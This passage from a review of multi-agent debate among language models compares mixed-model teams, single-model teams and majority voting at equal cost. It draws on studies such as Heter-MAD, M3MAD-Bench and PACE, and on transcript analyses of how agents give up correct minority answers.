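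Only one of these tests used a model known to have unusual training data. That model, DeepSeekMath, is small and was pre-trained on a large collection of mathematical web pages. On the competition problems in MATH, it scored 50.5% alone and GPT-4 scored 44.0%. A team of DeepSeekMath, GPT-4 and Claude 2 scored 58.3%, well above its best member. This is some of the best early evidence for the proposal, since a specialist in mathematics gained from working with two generalists. The evidence would be stronger if the team had included a general-purpose model of DeepSeekMath's size and design, because those two models would have differed only in the mathematical text used for training.

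Hegazy (2024), in *Diversity of Thought Elicits Stronger Reasoning Capabilities in Multi-Agent Debate Frameworks*, reported an even larger gain. A team of two Google models, Gemini-Pro and PaLM 2-M, and Mistral's Mixtral reached 91% on GSM8K after four rounds, while three copies of Gemini-Pro reached 82%. Alone, the three models scored 78%, 70% and 64%. The mixed team beat its best member by 13 points, so it did more than copy that model's answers. But Gemini-Pro also summarised each round of the debate, which gave it more influence than the other two, and the scores don't show how much of the gain a simple vote would have produced.

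### Choosing a model at random for each call

By 2025 there were many debate methods, but their inventors had mostly tested them on different tasks. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and each method could make about six model calls per question. In the main comparison, each debate used copies of one model.

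The methods rarely beat the baseline, which was a single answer from a model told to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Across the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, the most successful methods beat it by a statistically significant margin in only 13.9% of cases, and one method never did. The protocol of Du and colleagues, one of the most successful, tied with the baseline in 44.4% of cases and lost in 41.7%. Self-consistency usually did even better than the baseline on tasks where voting was possible.

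Zhang and colleagues explain why earlier papers had been more favourable to debate. In 34 of 45 cases with GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a model that received only the question. A single model that reasoned before answering could therefore have produced much of the improvement that those papers appeared to get from debate.

They suspected that the debates failed because copies of one model give each other too little new information. To test this, they changed the existing methods so that each call goes at random to GPT-4o-mini or a Llama model, and called the result Heter-MAD. In a debate with three agents and two rounds, the same model writes all three first answers a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). One model may also write an agent's first answer and the other revise it.

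The table gives average accuracy over the nine benchmarks. The last two columns are differences in percentage points.

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed | Gain over the average | Gain over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' protocol | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | +5.8 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | +2.9 | +0.3 |
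| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues say the change improved every debate method they considered, which is true if the mixed debate is compared with the average of the two single-model debates. They report the gains as relative percentages, so the 4.6-point gain in the first row becomes 6.4%. Someone who already had GPT-4o-mini would have gained about two points with two of these methods and almost nothing with ChatEval, and would have lost accuracy with AgentVerse.

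In the two cases with gains of over two points, the mixed debates did better than the stronger model's own debates, even though half of the calls went to a model whose own debates scored four to seven points lower. The stronger model's presence alone can't explain that result, so combining the two models must have helped on some questions, through either discussion or the vote.

But the mixed debates were compared with weak baselines. GPT-4o-mini, answering each question once with chain-of-thought prompting, averaged 77.0% on the same nine benchmarks, slightly better than the best mixed debate in the table, which used about six calls per question. Mixing models had roughly recovered the accuracy the stronger model lost through debate. A vote over several of GPT-4o-mini's answers would have been a harder test, and equal-budget studies have since compared Heter-MAD with this kind of vote.

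### Between the worst team and the best

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) explicitly compared mixed teams with the best single-model team. They built the teams from open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and InternLM3 for text and three models that accept images for questions about images. They tried three forms of debate. The first was Du and colleagues' protocol. In the second, Div-MAD, one agent has to argue against the other. In the third, DMAD, each agent follows a different reasoning strategy, such as writing a short program or first stating the general principle behind a question.

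The table shows average accuracy on three text benchmarks and three image benchmarks, with up to 500 questions from each.

| Debate method | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' protocol, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Div-MAD, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| DMAD, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Du and colleagues' protocol, images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
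| Div-MAD, images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| DMAD, images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

The mixed teams did far better than the worst single-model teams, but only one of the six clearly beat the best. Even that win is doubtful, because in the study's main results a Div-MAD team of only Qwen2.5-VL agents averaged 49.5% on the three image benchmarks. That is higher than the 46.0% the table lists as the best single-model score, and almost equal to the mixed team's score. In the main results, InternLM3 teams also scored 68.2% with Div-MAD and 70.6% with DMAD on the text benchmarks, so the mixed teams may have trailed by more than the table shows.

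The tie in the first row is more favourable to mixing than it looks, because the best single-model team was not the same on every task:

| Team, with Du and colleagues' protocol | MATH | MMLU | MedMCQA, medical questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 55.8 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| InternLM3 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 60.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 78.6 | 73.8 | 56.4 | 69.6 |

The 72.9% listed for the best single-model team is the average of the highest scores in each column. To reach it without mixing, a user would have to know in advance that Qwen2.5 was best at mathematics, InternLM3 at general academic questions and Llama 3.1 at medicine. The mixed team did as well without that knowledge. It also scored 0.7 points higher than InternLM3, the best choice if one model had to be used for all three tasks, though a difference that small could be chance. A mixed team can therefore be useful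 when nobody knows which model suits a task, even if it never solves anything that the right model would have missed.

Li and colleagues conclude that differences between models do not necessarily lead to distinct ways of reasoning. Their accuracy scores can't establish this, because a mixed team that only matches its best member may either lack variety or fail to use it. In the earlier example, the team of two As and a C scored no better than A alone, although C could answer 15 questions that A could not. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require knowing the coverage of the members' first answers.

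### Why the studies disagree

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing helped because they compared mixed debates with the average single-model result, while Li and colleagues found that it usually didn't because they compared mixed teams with the best single-model result. Compared with the best result, the changes across the two studies range from a gain of a few points to a loss of a few points.

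The choice of baseline can't explain the large gains that Chen and colleagues and Hegazy reported over their teams' best members. Similar ability among the members doesn't seem to explain them either. The members were about equally good on StrategyQA, but ReConcile gained most over single-model debate on the date task, where Claude 2 scored 78.7% alone and Bard only 50.2%. The models of 2023 may have differed more in what they knew than current models do, or ReConcile's extra steps may have helped the models make better use of their differences. Both explanations remain possible because nobody has repeated these experiments with the same procedures and current models.

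Scores can also depend heavily on how the test is run. When asked MMLU questions directly, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues and 82.2% in those of Li and colleagues. With chain-of-thought prompting, it scored 80.7% and 82.4%. The two groups used different samples of questions, different sampling temperatures and probably different prompts, and Li and colleagues used a specially trained model to judge whether each answer was correct. Li and colleagues also found that debate among copies of GPT-4o-mini beat a single chain-of-thought answer by about two points on average, while Zhang and colleagues found that it lost by nearly three. Because the same model's score on direct questions differed by 17 points between laboratories, a two-point gain from mixing models is meaningful only if the same laboratory tested the mixed and single-model teams in the same way.

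Comparisons also need to account for how strong each team's members are. Ferreira and colleagues sort their models into strong, middling and weak by how well each does alone, and consider these groups when forming mixed teams. Researchers can then compare teams of similar ability, so they are less likely to mistake the effect of one good model for a benefit of mixing different models.

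## Mixed teams compared with voting at equal cost

Discussion in a mixed team is only worthwhile if it beats a vote among the same models over the same number of separate answers. Few studies make this comparison. Of the studies surveyed in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 81.5% used single-model teams and 27.8% used mixed ones (some used both). Studies of mixed teams may also use a control that is easier to beat. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026), for example, compares a mixed debate with a vote over only the agents' first answers. A debate that beats this vote may do so because of the extra answers it generates in later rounds.

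### Three rounds of debate or nine separate answers

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting, using the same number of answers for each. They ran more than 5,500 debates and controls with 23 open-weight models from eleven vendors. The five tasks were arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU, everyday questions from CommonsenseQA, and short biographies of computer scientists. From 19 of the models they built 80 three-model teams, eight for each possible combination of strong, middling and weak members. Each team debated for three rounds and also took a vote over nine separate answers, three from each model.

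Debate scored slightly lower than voting on the four tasks that a program could score. The debating teams averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a deficit of 1.04 points before rounding, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.61. Debate scored higher in 83 of the 320 comparisons between a team's debate and its own vote, and the median difference was zero. Every team answered the same 100 questions per task, so the interval reflects only variation among teams. A repeat with different questions gave a similar deficit of 0.93 points.

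The table shows the results by task. The first three columns are percentages averaged over the 23 single models, and the last is the difference in points for the 80 mixed teams.

| Task | One answer | Debate among three copies | Vote over nine answers | Mixed debate minus mixed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | −1.45 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | −1.10 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | −0.01 |
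| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | −1.61 |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer on the three tasks where the models had room to improve, but it showed no gain over nine votes from the same model. In mixed teams, debate did slightly worse against the vote on three of the four tasks, even though mixing the models might have given the agents more to learn from one another.

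Results varied more for teams with other line-ups. When two models shared three places, debate scored 2.68 points lower than voting if the stronger model held two places and 1.63 lower if the weaker one did, though the second difference could be chance. Teams of four models, with one filling two of the five places, scored about the same as a vote over 15 answers. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the deficit was largest for the least diverse teams and vanished for the most diverse. However, the four-model teams also had more agents, so their size may explain the improvement instead. Debate clearly beat the vote in only one of the 20 comparisons (five line-ups on four tasks), by 2.80 points on MMLU, when the weakest of four models filled two places. One such result could easily arise by chance, and the vote was clearly better in five of the other 19.

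The members' ability made more difference than their variety. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7% in debate, and teams of three weak ones scored 75.6%. The strong teams were also the only combination in which debate beat the vote by a statistically significant margin, 0.44 points. Teams of one middling and two weak models scored 2.87 points lower in debate than in the vote. This fits the theory that agents need to be able to check each other's claims. But the strong teams' lead is small and rests on eight teams, so it justifies testing stronger models but doesn't yet show that debate suits them.

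The vote could have done better still. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its accuracy on the task, the lead over debate grew from 1.04 to 1.35 points, and it was again 1.35 when they applied the same weights to the second set of questions. The choice of weights matters. A standard formula gives a model that is right with probability *p* a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is negative below 50%. It would count the vote of a model that is right 40% of the time as evidence against that model's answer. This makes sense for a yes-or-no question, but on a question with four options, 40% is well above the 25% expected from guessing. With *m* options, the right formula is

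ln(*p*(*m* − 1) / (1 − *p*))

which gives the same model a positive weight of ln 2, or about 0.69. Votes with these weights beat debate by 1.11 points on the first set of questions and 1.30 on the second. The incorrect formula made the vote worse than debate, though not by a statistically significant margin.

### Why corrected mistakes did not give debate the lead

Debate in mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% in single-model teams. This is one of the clearest signs that agents built on different models can learn from one another. But part of the difference may come from how the wrong majorities form. When copies of one model agree on a wrong answer, it is often the answer that model gives most of the time, so there may be no copy with the right answer to dissent. When two different models agree on a mistake, a third is more likely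 to disagree.

A vote over nine answers also corrects many wrong majorities among three. If answers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a vote over three is right 78.4% of the time and a vote over nine 90.1%. A debate that overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities would gain 0.637 × 21.6 = 13.8 points, reaching 92.2% if it overturned no right majorities. If it overturned more than 2.6% of those, it would do worse than the nine-answer vote. Extra votes help real models less than this because their errors are correlated, but debate still has to make up for both the votes it gives up and the right answers it loses. In the debates of Ferreira and colleagues, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, so the losses offset about half of the gains.

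Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through three more. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked after one exchange and then fell by more than two points. The first improvement can't all be attributed to discussion, because that exchange also doubled the number of answers.

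In 19 comparisons on knowledge questions, debate within mixed teams of weak and middling models beat the team's best member by at least ten points. But voting gained more on average in those comparisons (16.4 points, against 13.5 for debate), even though they were selected because debate did well. In 22 other comparisons only voting gained at least ten points, and in four only debate did. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the combination of models, and they recommend pooling votes from different small models without debate.

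Mixing models may account for less of the gain than these results suggest, because they compare a team's many answers with a single answer from its best member. More answers from one model can also produce large gains. On MMLU, a vote over nine of the model's own answers raised Mistral 7B from 40% to 59% and Llama 3.2 3B from 17% to 45%. Llama's initial 17% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of its answers, and nine attempts gave the program more chances to find a readable one. A vote over nine answers from the best member would be a better baseline for judging what the other models contribute.

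Other ways of making the agents differ gave debate no advantage either. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks only in koans, and had each model debate using the three personas that it represented most differently. Average accuracy over the four tasks was 81.9%, compared with 84.4% for debate without personas and 84.8% for the vote. As on MMLU, three nearly identical personas did more harm than the most distinct ones, lowering accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. The researchers infer that playing any role uses up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. Personas lowered accuracy less in more capable models, which supports this explanation. Varying the sampling temperature changed the accuracy of votes by less than half a point on average.

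### Faults that handicapped one side

Ferreira and colleagues first found a larger deficit for debate, but most of it came from a fault in the set-up. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a debate, the text each agent must read grows every round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. For five models, the discussion filled the window and left no room for a reply, so the agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. In debates among seven copies of one Qwen3.5 model, at least 93% of the final answers were empty on three of the tasks.

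With this fault, single-model debates trailed the vote by 1.84 points. Leaving out the affected runs cut the gap to 0.30 points, and rerunning them with a larger window cut it to 0.06. Earlier studies that found debate harmful could have had the same problem if their models wrote long reasoning and nobody counted the empty answers.

The correction concerns single-model teams, so it doesn't explain the mixed teams' deficit of 1.04 points. Ferreira and colleagues state that all their main figures come from corrected runs. The pattern of results also makes empty answers an unlikely cause. Small context windows affected the Qwen3.5 models most, and those models did well enough alone to count as strong. Overflow should therefore have hurt the strongest teams most, but they were the only teams that did better by debating than by voting.

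A second fault favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, debate led the vote by 3.2 points across the 23 models. The software had mistakenly limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of 40,960. This hurt the vote more, because agents answering alone ran out of tokens mid-derivation, while debating agents could start from their peers' answers and finish sooner. With the limit corrected, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%, a difference well within chance. In the corrected runs, debate typically produced only 0.6 times as much text as the vote for about the same accuracy, though its agents also had to read one another's long responses.

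### Separating coordination, sampling and thinking

A system of several agents can beat a single answer because the agents communicate, the system generates more answers, or it reasons for longer. In *PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proposes a way to tell these explanations apart. Researchers using it record six quantities for each method: thinking tokens, total tokens, money spent, time, number of independent answers, and use of outside tools. They must choose which of these to match across methods before they see the results.

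The method also has a rule for comparisons with unequal resources. A debate shows that communication helps only if it beats a baseline without communication that used at least as much of the chosen resources. A benefit is ruled out if a baseline does as well as the debate without using more resources. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, debate gained 4.5 points over a single answer, but a vote over the debate's own first answers gained 7.6. The vote must have used fewer resources than the full debate, so its 3.1-point lead counts against debate even though the comparison was unequal.

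Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many separate answers would use the same total number of tokens as a debate. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single question and answer, the number is

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

The first term counts the answers the agents write, and the second counts the answers they read, since each agent reads *K* − 1 others in every round after the first. For three agents and three rounds, the total is 9 + 12*r*, or 15 answers when the question and the answer are equally long. The total is higher if agents reread the whole discussion each round. The single-model debates of Ferreira and colleagues used 3.4 times the tokens of nine separate answers, which is equivalent to about 31 answers, although votes beyond the ninth may add little.

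The thinking budget can also change the result. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, compared a single agent with several kinds of team on the same budget of thinking tokens. With only 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, debate averaged 38.0% and the single agent 39.0%. An experiment with a very small budget could therefore show an advantage for debate that disappears when the budget is larger.

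*PACE* also pools results from nine published studies, covering 516 configurations of multi-agent systems. The table shows the average difference in accuracy between these systems and three kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | Comparisons | Multi-agent system minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several independent answers | 360 | −5.1 points |
| A baseline with at least one cost matched | 114 | −1.2 points |

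The last two rows together average −4.2 points, and the multi-agent system did not beat the baseline in 74% of these comparisons. Of the 123 results that appeared to be gains over a single answer, 53 were no longer gains when the baseline used several answers. In a statistical model that allows for differences between studies, the odds of a correct answer are 18% lower for the multi-agent systems. If the baseline were right 75% of the time, the multi-agent system would be right about 71% of the time. The model's range for a new study is wide, from about 64% to 77%, so a small benefit would not be surprising.

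These averages need some care because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not select the nine studies at random, and six of them were designed to audit the claims made for multi-agent systems. The row with matched costs is the closest to a fair test and has the smallest deficit, but it draws on only two studies. The one favourable average comes from a workshop study in which debate scored 70.0% and a vote scored 68.7% with comparable amounts of computing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that this difference is within the workshop study's margin of error. It adds that every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model in that study scored below a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate among open-weight models beat voting slightly on average, with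 many wins and losses cancelling out.

The pooled figures are also weak evidence about mixed teams. They leave out Heter-MAD, in which Zhang and colleagues pick a model at random for each call, because they never compared it with self-consistency. They compared it instead with the average of one chain-of-thought answer from each model, so we can't tell from its reported gains whether discussion between different models beats a vote. The closest substitute is the mixed teams of Ferreira and colleagues, although each of their agents kept the same model throughout.

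Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a small trial that combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on 250 questions. The correlation between the two models' successes was 0.175 lower than between copies of one model. Less correlated errors are supposed to be the main benefit of a mixed team, but voting improved by only 0.3 points. One pair of small models can't settle whether mixing helps, and a weaker partner can cancel the benefit of independence.

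In the main experiment, five copies of Llama debated for three rounds on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A user who took agreement as a sign of reliability would be misled far more often after a debate.

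*PACE* includes a proof that agents who have all received the same evidence can't add information about the answer by talking, though discussion could still help them use that evidence better. Models trained on different data are more promising, because each may have learned something missing from the others' training data. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested agents with different evidence by giving each of five Llama agents four shared clues that pointed to a wrong candidate and two private clues that pointed to the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 separate answers. But picking one of the four candidates at random would succeed 25% of the time, and one agent that had all the clues succeeded 92.5% of the time. Different knowledge can help a discussion only if the agents mention it, and all five agents mentioned both of their private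 clues in only 6.0% of cases.

### Small models and short questions

Ferreira and colleagues used small models partly because they still get enough questions wrong for debate to make a difference. Their results may not carry over to larger models, which might be better at judging an argument. Results for Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the pool, weakly support this possibility. Its three-persona debates beat its nine-answer vote by 87% to 83% on MMLU and 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA, but these are one model's scores on only 100 questions per task.

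Except for the biographies, the questions were also short and had answers that a program could check. The control for the biographies is hard to interpret. Claims from debates among copies of one model were 55.6% accurate, compared with 64.6% for claims from nine separate biographies. But the researchers pooled the claims from those nine biographies for scoring and didn't use a vote to choose one, so the 64.6% figure doesn't describe any single text that a user could receive.

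Searches of the preprint literature found no equal-cost test of discussion in a mixed team of 2026 frontier models. Voting may work differently for such models. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested recent models on decisions about legal documents and found that voting over three repeated calls barely changed accuracy. With a fixed prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times to each of 30 items, so voting over its answers could not correct any errors. If other frontier models are as consistent, adding a different model could help more than asking the same one again. That would strengthen the case for a mixed team, but the team might still do best by voting rather than discussing.

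*Reasoning Jury* (2026) comes closest to the missing test. It uses a panel of five models, including GPT-5.4, to evaluate written chains of reasoning, and compares deliberation with ways of combining the models' separate judgements. Majority voting had a recall of only 63.0%, so it missed more than a third of what it should have picked out. Accepting a claim from any panel member raised recall to 88.4%. A useful observation that only one model makes will always lose a majority vote, so the best alternative to discussion depends on the task. The separate judgements came from the first phase alone, so deliberation used more computation.

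## Transcript studies: what happens to minority answers during discussion

Some researchers record every agent's answer after each round of a debate. Unlike a final score, these records show whether an agent with a correct but unpopular answer persuades the others or switches to their answer.

### Strong and weak models in one team

Wynn and Satija formed every possible three-agent team from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Alone, these models answered 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% of MMLU questions correctly. Each team answered 100 questions per task and exchanged answers twice, and the results are averages over five runs. The table shows the accuracy of a vote over the first answers, then of a vote after the debate, for six of the ten teams.

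| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

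Across all ten teams, debate lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 comparisons for mixed teams and 6 of 9 for single-model teams. The average loss was 2.0 points for mixed teams and 2.5 for single-model teams, so mixing models did little to prevent the loss and was not its main cause. Every team lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, but six of the ten gained on GSM8K, where agents can check one another's arithmetic. Debate lowered average accuracy even though it produced nine answers per question and voting produced only three.

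Accuracy fell in several teams where the stronger model had the majority. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini outnumbered a weaker model, the team never lost more than 2.2 points, and a loss that small could be due to chance. Teams of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every task. Teams of three Llama agents also lost about four points, so Mistral's presence explains only about half of the larger loss.

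The team with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU, but its final score of 63.4% was far below the 82.6% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. The debate beat the team's best member in only one of the 21 mixed-team results, by 1.4 points on GSM8K.

Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Some kept a correct answer through the first exchange but gave it up in the second. These counts explain why accuracy fell, but they don't prove that agents prefer bad arguments, because an agent that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If an agent with 75 right answers out of 100 abandons 8% of them and corrects 20% of its 25 wrong ones, it loses six right answers and gains five, even though it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one.

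Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, which is when a team most needs them to keep it. Wynn and Satija see this as evidence of social influence, though question difficulty may explain part of it. An agent that is alone in answering a hard question correctly may have guessed, and might have changed its answer on a second attempt even without peers. Ability alone did not determine which agents abandoned correct answers. On GSM8K, both GPT-4o-mini and Mistral were far less likely than Llama to do so.

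The researchers also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their total. This did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases they became more common. Telling an agent to be correct does not give it a better way to recognise the correct answer.

### Debate compared with revising alone

An agent may change its answer whenever it gets a second attempt, so an experiment needs a control in which agents revise without reading their peers' responses. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included this control, in which each agent reconsidered its own answer in isolation. Each debating team consisted of ten copies of one Qwen, Llama or Ministral model with seven or eight billion parameters, and debated for three rounds on difficult versions of GSM8K and MMLU.

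Revising alone was at least as accurate in every configuration, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The researchers found three ways in which debate went wrong, to different degrees in different models:

- Agents adopted the most common answer, at a rate of up to 85.5%.
- Their peers' reasoning dislodged answers that had been correct, at a rate of up to 70.0%.
- The final vote discarded correct answers that at least one agent had given. The resulting gap between coverage and accuracy reached 32.3 points.

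All three figures are the highest from any configuration, so a typical debate did less damage. Frequently adopting the majority answer is also harmless when the majority is right.

Another control gave agents reasoning from unrelated problems. If an agent drops a correct answer after reading this text, it was not responding to an argument against that answer, so the control can separate the effect of extra text from the effect of what peers say about the question.

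Conformity was high even when each agent read only two of its nine peers, and it was higher when the first answers were more diverse. Increasing variety before a discussion may therefore not protect minority answers. But every team consisted of copies of one model that differed only through random sampling, so an agent with an unusual answer might have given the common one on another run. A model that learned its unusual answer from different training data might hold to it more firmly, but the experiment did not test this.

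### Little new in the second round

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) examined how much new material agents contribute when they share both a model and a set of documents. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents judged whether a passage of evidence supported a claim. Their prompts made one a skeptic, one an advocate for the claim and one an expert in the subject. They judged separately, then read one another's arguments and judged again.

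Ji used embeddings to measure how far each second-round argument was from everything written in the first round. On this scale, 0 means the argument adds nothing new in meaning. The median was 0.068 over about 61,000 observations, and 95% of the arguments scored below 0.347. The median distance was 0.145 from the agent's own first argument and 0.088 from its peers' arguments. This could mean that agents borrowed from their peers, but each agent has two peers, and a larger body of text is more likely to contain a close match.

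According to Ji, a second round could introduce new evidence or a new inference, or it could change how readily the agents accept a claim on the evidence they already have. The results favour the second explanation. Such a change helps when the agents had been too strict or too lenient, and hurts otherwise.

An argument at a small distance can still be useful, since pointing out one wrong date may change which verdict is right while adding few words. On one dataset, agents that could read the full history of the previous round were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when the history was hidden, so old material can be worth rereading. The study's main accuracy figures are less informative about debate because they compare the panel with a single GPT-5 mini judge, which mixes the effect of discussion with the difference between the models.

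Changing the agents' personas also had limited value. Ji had a program repeatedly rewrite the three prompts to improve the panel. The best rewrite raised accuracy by 5.8 points in one test and 5.0 in another, but the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong with every version of the prompts. Ji suggests that reliable gains may require different models or different evidence, but did not test either.

### Persuasion and conformity

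An agent is persuaded when the content of an argument changes its answer. It conforms when its answer changes because of how many agents support another answer, or because of some other feature unrelated to the argument. Both can produce the same change, and neither is always good or bad. A clever argument can persuade an agent of something false, and following a large majority is often sensible.

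To tell whether an agent is responding to the number of peers who disagree with it or to the content of their arguments, a researcher has to vary one and keep the other fixed. If the agent adopts its peers' answer more often as more of them repeat the same argument, it is responding to their number. If a sound argument changes its answer more often than an unsound one with equal support, it is responding to the content. A lone correct agent that wins over a majority is good evidence of persuasion, because it is outnumbered. The researcher still has to subtract the corrections that agents make when they revise alone.

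Varying the speaking order is another test, because a reason is equally good whether it comes first or last. When Ji had the same three roles speak in all six orders, accuracy on a set of scientific claims ranged from 73.2% to 81.2%. The first speaker tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured. Order mattered less on the other five datasets, where the range was between 1.6 and 4.0 points.

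The private critique that *Learning from Self-Debate* adds to Choi and colleagues' counting model puts the distinction into mathematical form. An agent's weights for the possible answers change after each round according to

new weights = old weights + *β* + *w* × *c*

Here *c* is the number of agents that gave each answer, and *w* is how strongly the agent responds to those numbers. Their product, *w* × *c*, represents conformity. The private critique, *β*, represents persuasion.

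In the earlier example of three agents with weights of 7 and 3, *w* is 1, and the counts add 2.1 to the right answer on average, which leaves the expected belief at 70%. Suppose a critique adds a further weight of 2. If 70% of this goes to the right answer, the expected belief stays at 70%. If 90% does, the critique adds 1.8 to the right answer, and the expected belief rises to (7 + 2.1 + 1.8) / 15 = 72.7%.

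The advantage of this critique over an uninformative one is 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4. Even if that advantage stays the same, the next two rounds add only 2.0 and 1.6 points, because the accumulated weights keep growing. The agents' answers also become more alike, so a vote over them gains less. The paper uses these two effects to explain why debates often improve at first and then level off or decline.

### Varied answers and honest confidence

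One way to protect minority answers is to make sure the discussion starts with some. Zhu and colleagues measured the correlation between the number of distinct first answers and the gain from debate across 26,624 cases. It was 0.070 for a Qwen model and 0.019 for a Llama model. Both correlations are statistically significant because the sample is so large, but initial diversity accounts for about 0.5% and 0.04% of the variation in gains.

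The researchers call the correlation weak but consider its direction meaningful. Difficulty could explain part of it, because they also found that harder datasets produced more varied first answers and left more room for debate to improve results. Their experiment with deliberately varied first answers is better evidence, since it changes diversity while keeping the questions the same.

Their other remedy trains agents to report their confidence accurately. In Ji's panel, confidence was a poor guide to whether a judgement was right. Second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness. Judgements with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, less often than those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

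Zhu and colleagues trained agents with a reward that depends on both confidence and correctness. Ignoring scaling factors, an agent that states confidence *w* receives ln *w* if it is right and ln(1 − *w*) if it is wrong. Its average reward is highest when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. For example, an agent that is right 70% of the time averages −0.61 if it states 0.7 but −0.76 if it states 0.9, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A further reward for correct answers after discussion teaches the agents to use the confidence that others report.

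The table shows average accuracy over the study's six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over five first answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Varying the first answers raised debate's scores from below the vote's to slightly above them. Confidence training added more, and using both beat the vote on every benchmark for both models. To test whether part of the gain came from training in general, the researchers also trained agents to choose the best answer without the confidence reward and gave them varied first answers. Those agents averaged 74.0% and 70.0%, so the confidence reward itself added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

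The vote in the table used the original models, whose first answers may have been worse than those of the trained models, so a vote among the trained agents would have been a fairer control. But the researchers also had ordinary and confidence-trained Qwen agents debate from the same first answers. The trained agents corrected more mistakes and kept more correct answers, so training did improve the discussion itself.

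### Passing on the messages that disagree

Agents can also be less exposed to repetition. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, added a filter between rounds:

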